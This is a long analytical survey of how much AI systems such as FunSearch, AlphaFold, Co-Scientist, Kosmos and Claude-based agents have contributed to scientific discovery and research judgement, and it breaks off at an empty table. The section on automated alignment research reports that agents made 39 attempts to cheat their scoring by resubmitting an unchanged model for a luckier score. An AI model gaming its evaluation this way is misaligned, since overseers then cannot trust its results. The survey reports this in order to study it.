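For the cap set in eight dimensions, FunSearch contributed a source of better candidates. The scorer can't have been the difficult part, because it only checks that no three lists add up to zero, which takes a few lines of code. Mathematicians had been able to run such a check for decades and had used it with other search methods without reaching 512. The skeleton narrowed the search, but "always take the highest priority first" is a standard programming technique and contains no insight about cap sets.

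The objection is stronger for the result on cap set capacity. FunSearch searched for admissible sets, which tell mathematicians how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Earlier researchers had developed this framework and used it to get a lower bound of 2.2180. People also spotted the symmetry that led to further progress. The discovery was therefore shared between people and the system, and a system given only the definition of a cap set might not have made it.

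Outside pure mathematics, writing the scorer can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some requirements became clear only after they had seen early results. If an engineer wants a bridge design that uses little steel but forgets to include wind in the scorer, the search will return a light bridge that would collapse in a storm. The engineer then adds wind, runs the search again and finds out what else was missing. Specialists know many such requirements that they have never written down, and this knowledge is a large part of routine expert work as well as research.

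People supplied even more for AlphaFold. DeepMind's researchers built evolutionary tables and the geometry of triangles into the network. By creating AlphaFold, they solved the famous open problem of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. AlphaFold's own discoveries are the individual structures. These count as novel because they are correct, useful and previously unknown, but they all answer the same question by the same method. AlphaFold also provides no theory of how a protein chain folds into its shape.

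Computers have helped to make discoveries for a long time, so using these systems as evidence that discovery is easy risks proving too much. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. People did not generally take this as evidence that research was easier than office work. AlphaFold is arguably closer to that program, or to a very good microscope, than to a scientist. FunSearch is less like an instrument, since its language model wrote functions that no person had specified, but it was still limited to what its scorer could evaluate.

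Specialised systems therefore refute the claim that every discovery requires general expert ability. They are weaker evidence against the joint-arrival view, because its defenders can say it applies only to systems that work from an ordinary description of a problem, as a professional does. On that reading, the human work of turning a problem into a scorer or a training set is part of the discovery, so AlphaFold and FunSearch did only some of the work.

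### General models on the same tasks

General models have since done some of this specialised work. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, relaying a report in Nature, describes tests of language models on protein problems in November 2026. Xinming Tu of the company Phylo found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than language models trained specifically on proteins. Claude could also perform a key stage of structure prediction. Some scientists suspect that the models are partly reproducing training data, which would make the comparison less impressive.

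OpenAI's models were still far behind specialised tools at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. GPT-6.2 did propose shapes for new proteins that bound to their targets in the laboratory, but specialised software supplied the sequences. A model can therefore be trained with far more compute than AlphaFold 2 and still be worse at AlphaFold's one task. Ranking tasks by the training compute they need makes sense only for systems that learn from similar data. Structure prediction is harder than much routine office work for a general model trained mostly on text, but a network trained on the protein archive learned it with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

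Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google disbanded the AlphaFold team to concentrate on its general Gemini models, and that John Jumper left for Anthropic. If structure prediction remains at a plateau, that may be partly because fewer people are working on it.

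## Discoveries tested in the laboratory

When GPT-6.2 proposes a shape for a new protein, nobody knows whether the protein works until someone has made it and mixed it with its target. A program can check even a very long Lean proof in minutes, but testing an idea in biology or chemistry can take weeks or years, and the result may be ambiguous. AI has produced fewer and smaller results in the laboratory sciences than in mathematics. One possible reason is that good ideas about nature are harder for AI to find than proofs, which would fit the far-end view. Another is that AI finds the ideas easily enough but then has to wait for experiments, which take time, money and skilled people. This explanation would fit the checkability view better.

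### Questions put to Google's Co-Scientist

In February 2025, Google announced Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini 2.0 models. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them as a referee would, and a third compares them in simulated debates. Other agents rewrite the winners, and the cycle repeats. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system used more test-time compute. But the system rates its own hypotheses, so laboratory tests are much better evidence.

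The best-known question put to Co-Scientist came from José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London, who asked why the same stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, turn up in very different species of bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. cf-PICIs build their own heads and spread between bacteria, taking genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance with them. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages and so can enter many hosts. The Imperial group had already found this in experiments but had not published it.

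The answer was new, but it combined findings that had already been published. In 2023 the same group had published a paper showing that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and Penadés told New Scientist that everything Co-Scientist needed was in the literature, in separate pieces. The system still had to infer that tails from many kinds of phage would explain the wide range of hosts. Penadés told the BBC that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years of work. AI therefore quickly reached an idea that had taken people a long time. However, the people who asked knew that the question had a good answer, an advantage that solvers of the First Proof problems also had.

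Gary Peltz's group at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term damage to the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targeting changes in how cells package and read their DNA, and experts selected the three top-ranked targets. The group then tested drugs against these targets on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer. Gottweis and colleagues call the targets novel, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the experiment confirmed that Co-Scientist can find good candidates in the literature, which is useful but doesn't show that it can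 produce ideas that are hard to come up with.

Google's team chose the third problem, finding existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists picked five candidates from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, halved the growth of most of the leukaemia cell lines at about 2 nanomolar. But it had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial on heavily treated patients, so its potency in the laboratory was a poor guide to its effect in those patients.

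The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, a research compound called KIRA6, worked. Biologists had studied its target in this leukaemia before, but not with this compound. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise one leukaemia line that was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the non-leukaemic control cells, but the results for the other lines look less encouraging.

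| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve growth | Relative to control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 0.06 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 0.8 |
| Control (TK6) | 180 nM | 1 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | 4.8 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose that halved the growth of the cancer cells would have affected the control cells more strongly. Seven drug combinations did somewhat better. The team tested each in two cell lines, and in eight of the 14 tests the drugs clearly strengthened each other's effects. Three tests gave mixed results and three showed no such effect.

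These rates are hard to interpret because the team did not test randomly chosen drugs for comparison. Slowing the growth of cancer cells in a dish is not rare. Eight of the 11 drugs in the combinations halved the growth of MOLM-13 cells on their own. The results seem to show only that the system generated candidates that received support in cell cultures, with experts guiding the work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how strongly scientists should word such claims, would allow no stronger conclusion.

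### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that also interprets the experiments (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025). It searches the literature, proposes an experiment for people to run, analyses the data, and revises its hypothesis. The researchers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and after a first round of tests it suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. Ripasudil increased the uptake of debris in cultured cells.

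Ghareeb and Chang write that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. But researchers had already studied the enzymes it blocks, called ROCK, in the wet form, so the new idea was close to existing work. They also describe the drug as "validated", which is a strong word for a result in cultured cells, because the disease develops over decades in living eyes. FutureHouse said the whole project took about two and a half months, while a trial in patients would take years.

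The successor to Robin works on data that scientists have already collected, so its runs don't depend on new experiments. *Kosmos* (2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours in which the system alternates between analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes a report. To measure the reports' accuracy, evaluators marked 102 statements from three of them as supported, refuted or unsure. They checked statements about data by trying to reproduce the results with their own analysis, and interpretations by judging whether they followed from the rest of the report.

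| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, the part closest to having an idea. With only 19 such statements, the true accuracy rate could be from about 36 to 77 percent, but the far-end view would predict lower accuracy here. Laboratory delays cannot explain these errors, because the data already existed. A supported statement may also not be new. Of the seven discoveries that the Kosmos team highlights, three repeated findings from manuscripts that the system had not read, and the team presents the other four as new.

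### Anthropic's enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

The most disputed laboratory result of 2026 began when biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes this request as "only high-level direction". According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, about 950 agent sessions processed 210 million tokens in 21 hours. OpenAI's agents used roughly 600 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

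The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In the DNA of some unusually large phages, one agent noticed a row of repeated units beside an odd-looking enzyme gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART and report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the units are about 200 DNA letters long. They also report that when such a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA, which suggests that the enzyme may work with a set of different RNAs.

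Nobody yet knows what ART does, so there is no effect to measure. The experiments haven't shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses the RNAs, or that it could be used to edit genes. Anthropic's chief executive called the result "preliminary", though he told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

A 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described the enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring region that does not code for a protein. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's narrower claim that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of one system.

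Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that his group had studied these enzymes for four years. By his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found them in 2022, and the group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude over three years of working with it. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing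 ART.

Mestre concedes he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" suggests. His view has some support. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, and the lead author used to work in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. The prompt was also a good hint, because biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and RNAs made from neighbouring DNA.

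Claude probably did not recite an answer from memory. In the session transcripts, it reads the DNA and remarks on the repeats, and Yoon and colleagues trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Some exposure to Mestre's work in training could still have made Claude look longer at these phages than at thousands of others. Someone could test this by running the same search with an open-weight model that another company released before the announcement. The search would take 210 million tokens, so the test would be cheap.

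If there was no leak, Claude rediscovered an unpublished result, much as Co-Scientist did with the phage tails. That is still evidence of ability, because the system did not have the answer. In both cases the AI's part took days or less. Anthropic's human scientists still have to work out what ART does, which will take much longer. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN (in a report carried by Scripps News) that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

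### New materials that may not be new

Google DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) proposed new materials on a much larger scale. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to estimate a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms, and used slower physics calculations to check its most promising suggestions. They reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of which should be stable, meaning that no mixture of known or predicted compounds with the same elements has lower energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

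In a 2024 paper in Chemistry of Materials, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many were minor variations on known materials, with one element swapped for a similar one, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. Most of the 381,000 may well be stable, but a stable crystal can still have no practical use. The team that made the predictions had chosen to predict stability because a computer can calculate it.

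People chose 58 compounds for the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to make. Calculations predicted that the compounds were stable, and the lab's literature search had not found them. Software trained on published recipes decided which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, robots carried out the steps, and another program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds (71 percent) in 17 days.

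Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerns disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals alternate in a regular pattern, but in a hot furnace the metals often mix at random over the same positions. The result is a different material, which chemists may have known for decades, and its X-ray pattern can look almost the same as that of the predicted crystal. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with about two thirds of the claimed successes.

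The A-Lab's robots removed most of the experimental delay, finishing 58 syntheses in under three weeks when a chemist might need months. By the critics' count, the laboratory still found nothing new, because the calculations proposed structures that do not form and the software misidentified what had formed instead. So slow experiments can't be the whole reason discovery is hard. The case also shows a weakness in automatic checking outside mathematics, since the A-Lab's program, unlike Lean's kernel, matched patterns and could confuse similar ones.

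### Predicting how cells respond

A model that could predict how switching a gene on or off affects a cell would save biologists many experiments. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to make such predictions. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning programs with deliberately simple methods.

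One test used data from an earlier experiment in which biologists had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The deep-learning programs learned from the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of boosting the other half. The crude method adds the effects of boosting each gene alone. If boosting gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units on a logarithmic scale, and boosting gene B raises it by one, the method predicts that boosting both will raise it by three. All the deep-learning programs had larger errors than this method, even though it cannot predict any interaction between A and B, which is the interesting part.

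The answers were already known, so nobody had to wait for laboratory results. This is the best evidence in the group that some problems in biology are hard for AI in themselves, but it has limits. Other researchers have since argued that common ways of scoring such predictions make the crude methods look better than they are, and that some deep-learning models do outperform them on better measures. The models were also specialised and fairly small. More data might solve the problem, as 50 years of protein structures did for AlphaFold, in which case the obstacle would again be the cost of experiments.

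### Drugs in clinical trials

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has a strong claim to the most advanced clinical result of any AI-found drug, if the term includes drugs that AI only helped to design. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it using physics simulations supported by machine learning. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that it had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval. However, another company already had an approved drug against the same target. People had supplied the idea of treating the disease through that target, and software helped find a better molecule.

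Rentosertib is the stronger case for AI. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and another to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. The target was an enzyme called TNIK, which researchers had studied mostly in connection with cancer. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

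A gain is remarkable in a disease where patients normally only lose capacity. But each group had about 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and a larger, longer trial would have to confirm the benefit. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, and the first trials then took several years.

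*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 completed phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate, but only four among ten phase 2 trials, about the same as for other drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe and reaches the right concentration in the body, which depends on the molecule. Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients, which also depends on whether its target matters in the disease. The numbers are small, and companies may have chosen their safest projects first. If the pattern holds, AI has improved the design of molecules more than the understanding of which targets matter in disease.

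### Ideas without hands, and hands without waiting

Two studies from 2026 come closer to changing one factor at a time. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks followed known methods and required no new ideas, so the study tested whether better advice would help beginners complete them. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

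These percentages correspond to about four and five people. The results are therefore consistent with AI raising the completion rate by roughly six percentage points or lowering it by nine. But AI clearly did not make most beginners competent experimenters in the weeks available. Most of the difficulty came from skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Newer models might give better advice, and trained scientists might make better use of it. The trial shows how much practical skill can matter even when the method is known, but it did not test whether AI can think of new experiments.

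The other result came from OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks, which reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make protein more cheaply with cell extracts. The model designed batches of recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost was 40 percent below the previous best. People chose the goal, and the companies demonstrated the saving on a single, easily measured protein. Still, a general-purpose model improved on published work within months once experiments were fast and each gave a numerical result.

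GPT-5 and the A-Lab both used robots, but only GPT-5 had a reliable measurement of the result it was meant to improve. The A-Lab had to determine whether a powder was a new material, a question of interpretation that experts still argue about. The contrast suggests that automation will speed up the search for better recipes and designs sooner than the search for new mechanisms. In the same CNN report on Scripps News, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that robots are not yet close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, so in most of biology even the search for better recipes and designs still depends on people.

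The two reasons for slow progress are also hard to separate, because slow experiments make good ideas harder to find. A wrong hypothesis about a disease may survive for years, whereas a mathematician can discard a failed proof in an afternoon. Journals also publish few negative results, and Gottweis and colleagues list this as a limitation of Co-Scientist. A system that learns from the literature is mostly exposed to ideas that worked, so it may propose an idea that other laboratories have already abandoned without publishing. Faster experiments would test ideas sooner and, if laboratories recorded the failures, would also give AI better material for its next proposals.

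## Controlled tests of research judgement

Proofs of stated problems don't show whether AI can choose a good question, design a study and recognise an answer worth having, an ability researchers often call research taste. Machine learning is a good field for testing this because its experiments run on computers and often finish within hours, so slow laboratories can't explain poor research by AI. No program can score research taste directly, so most tests rely on experts to grade ideas or papers, and experts often disagree.

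### Ideas judged before anyone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias, and wrote one proposal for $300. Every proposal had to be about prompting, or better ways to instruct a model without retraining it. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up papers on the same topics and generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, and the agent ranked these by comparing them in pairs.

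A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10. One set of AI ideas was the agent's own top choices, and the paper's first author picked the other set from the agent's output.

| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
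|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on novelty in all three of Si and colleagues' main tests, and the difference was statistically significant each time. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant. However, the experts probably didn't submit their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts ranked the idea they submitted at about the top 43 percent of their past ideas.

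The reviewers' judgements were also imprecise. When the researchers split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether both chose the same best and worst ideas, the halves agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10). The study therefore shows that AI proposals looked newer to experts who spent about half an hour on each, but not that they were better research.

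### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly chosen idea within their preferred topics. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and experts the other 19, but the researchers were not told the source. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. A separate group of 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, scored the results.

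| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | After | AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures and ended up slightly lower. When each idea is counted once, none of the differences between the two groups' final scores is significant. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

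The two results differ mainly because the second group of reviewers could see how the projects turned out. Reviewers of a bare proposal often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of a finished project could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or lacked a comparison with earlier methods. Changes made during the projects explain little of the difference. Six AI ideas had called for people to rate the outputs, and the researchers carrying them out used automatic ratings instead to save money, but leaving out those six doesn't alter the conclusions.

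Selection probably contributed too. The agent submitted the most promising of about 200 distinct ideas per topic, and choosing proposals that look good tends to favour some that look better than they are. The novelty scores support this explanation. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after the experiments were run, although running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. A stricter second panel can't explain the drop, because the experts' ideas lost almost nothing.

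The follow-up also tested the experts' judgement, and they did poorly. For most measures, scores from before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated, and AI ideas with higher excitement scores beforehand tended to score slightly lower on excitement afterward than other AI ideas. If experienced researchers can't tell from a proposal whether a small project will succeed, expecting AI to do so is a demanding standard. The study is also limited to prompting research and a model from 2024.

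### Two unpublished questions and two rejections

Modern agents can carry out their own ideas, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. The team took the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent had to write a paper answering each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model normally handles, for instance because a bank's new customers are much younger than its old ones.

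The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for graphics processors, and internet access. They did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the original authors had started with. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Of the 11 who answered the question about errors, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

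The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments on personas "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had chosen its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had concluded from the failure of a few of its detectors that no detector of that kind could work. Both found the data poorly chosen and the writing nearly impenetrable.

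The logs show that the agents gave up on their ideas too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, each after a small test, and never tried another approach to the question, though it had 110 hours left. Both agents had an AI reviewer grade their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

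Some of these failures were in routine work and have little to do with discovery. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. The rejections therefore don't by themselves show that research needs a special ability. But the papers would have been rejected anyway for bad judgement about data and premature conclusions.

Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and had co-written the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Nobody gave a good human researcher the same question and six days as a comparison, and a paper written that quickly might also have been rejected. When the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent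 showed most of the same weaknesses, though it did test its ideas on real-world data and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger model Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on the model tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery, and giving harmful answers to cleverly worded requests. Each kind had three to five public benchmarks. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind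 of behaviour for up to 48 hours and could build on each other's results.

A method's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If training raises a model from 40 out of 100 to 70, the method scores 50%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

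For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the average human idea closed 20 percent, although the best human idea came much closer to the agents' result.

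Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and never saw its results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Many of these ideas might have worked after one correction.

At 150 attempts in 48 hours, the agents would have made about 20 in the 6.4 hours they took to pass the best human idea. The humans had about four untested ideas per behaviour. This suggests that the agents won by trying and revising many methods, and the comparison offers little evidence that their judgement was better at the start.

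A second experiment bears more directly on judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, a researcher's advice on where to start seems to add nothing. But people had already made the choices that require the most taste by deciding which behaviours matter and how to measure them. Both groups of agents also read the same survey of published human work.

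The agents' methods were mostly unoriginal. On flattery, 98 percent adapted one published technique, in which the model learns from its own better answers. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on one behaviour and worse on another.

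### Papers sent to reviewers

The Japanese company Sakana AI tried a more public test of whole research projects. Its system, the AI Scientist, chooses hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes the paper. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the first version tended to run short-sighted experiments. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues later showed a similar tendency. The second version of the AI Scientist explores a tree of alternatives and continues from the best-performing code.

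In 2025 Sakana submitted three of its papers, which people had selected from a larger number, to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it after the review, as agreed in advance. Sakana describes the review as rigorous. The Decoder reports that workshops typically accept 60 to 70 percent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for main conferences. At that rate, a workshop would accept about two of three average papers. The Decoder also reports that Sakana itself judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

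The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of a leading language-processing association in 2025, with people helping on the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. This is a higher bar, but acceptance depends partly on chance. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Because an AI paper is cheap to produce, a developer can submit many and report only those accepted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026) acknowledges that such systems could overwhelm reviewers and add noise to the literature.

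Some submissions contain basic errors. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* describes two AI-written papers that the journal IEEE Access rejected. The first cited invented references. The second, which an automated system called FARS wrote within a day, had figures containing random dots and lines with meaningless labels.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim. It reports that Google's research agent beat the best human result, by 25 percent on average, on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, all with an established measure of success. Its claim that the agent's papers are better than typical accepted ones is weaker, because it rests on scores from AI reviewers. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, also recommended accepting early drafts of the two papers that the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected.

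### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both Anthropic's study and the main runs of Kirgis and colleagues, so a difference between models can't explain the different outcomes. Spending doesn't explain them either, since five of Anthropic's agents at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 over 48 hours, and model time for the two rejected papers cost roughly $1,000 and $1,200.

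Project length matters less than one might expect. Anthropic also ran groups of 12 agents on two larger models for a week, longer than either agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had, and they still made steady progress. But Anthropic's agents received a score after every attempt, while those in the other study could work for a day without learning whether they were closer to a good paper.

A clear goal and criticism were not enough for the agents. "Build a detector" is a fairly definite request, but the agent had to decide which data would make a fair test, and it chose artificial examples that were too weak to support its conclusion. The agents' AI reviewer repeatedly told them that the paper was inadequate, but they couldn't tell from a rejection whether their last change had helped, as they could have from a score that rose from 31 to 34.

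An automatic measure of progress is therefore the best explanation of the difference, which supports the checkability view. The measure can be inexact, since in the week-long runs it came from another AI that judged simulated conversations, but it must be hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught 39 of 1,601 attempts at cheating, most of which resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research has no dependable measure, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice.

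The two studies also used different standards, so their results are harder to compare. Anthropic's agents only had to improve a score, while those in the other study had to satisfy experts who wanted something original. Nobody has asked conference reviewers to grade Anthropic's methods, and since nearly all the methods for flattery varied one published technique, some might well have been rejected too.

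### Whether research taste comes later

Some argue that research taste is a separate ability that AI will acquire later than technical skill. The rejected papers fit this view well, because the agents could do everything except decide what was worth doing after their first ideas failed. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a larger example from autumn 2026, in which nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People set the general directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human ones.

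| Average score (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
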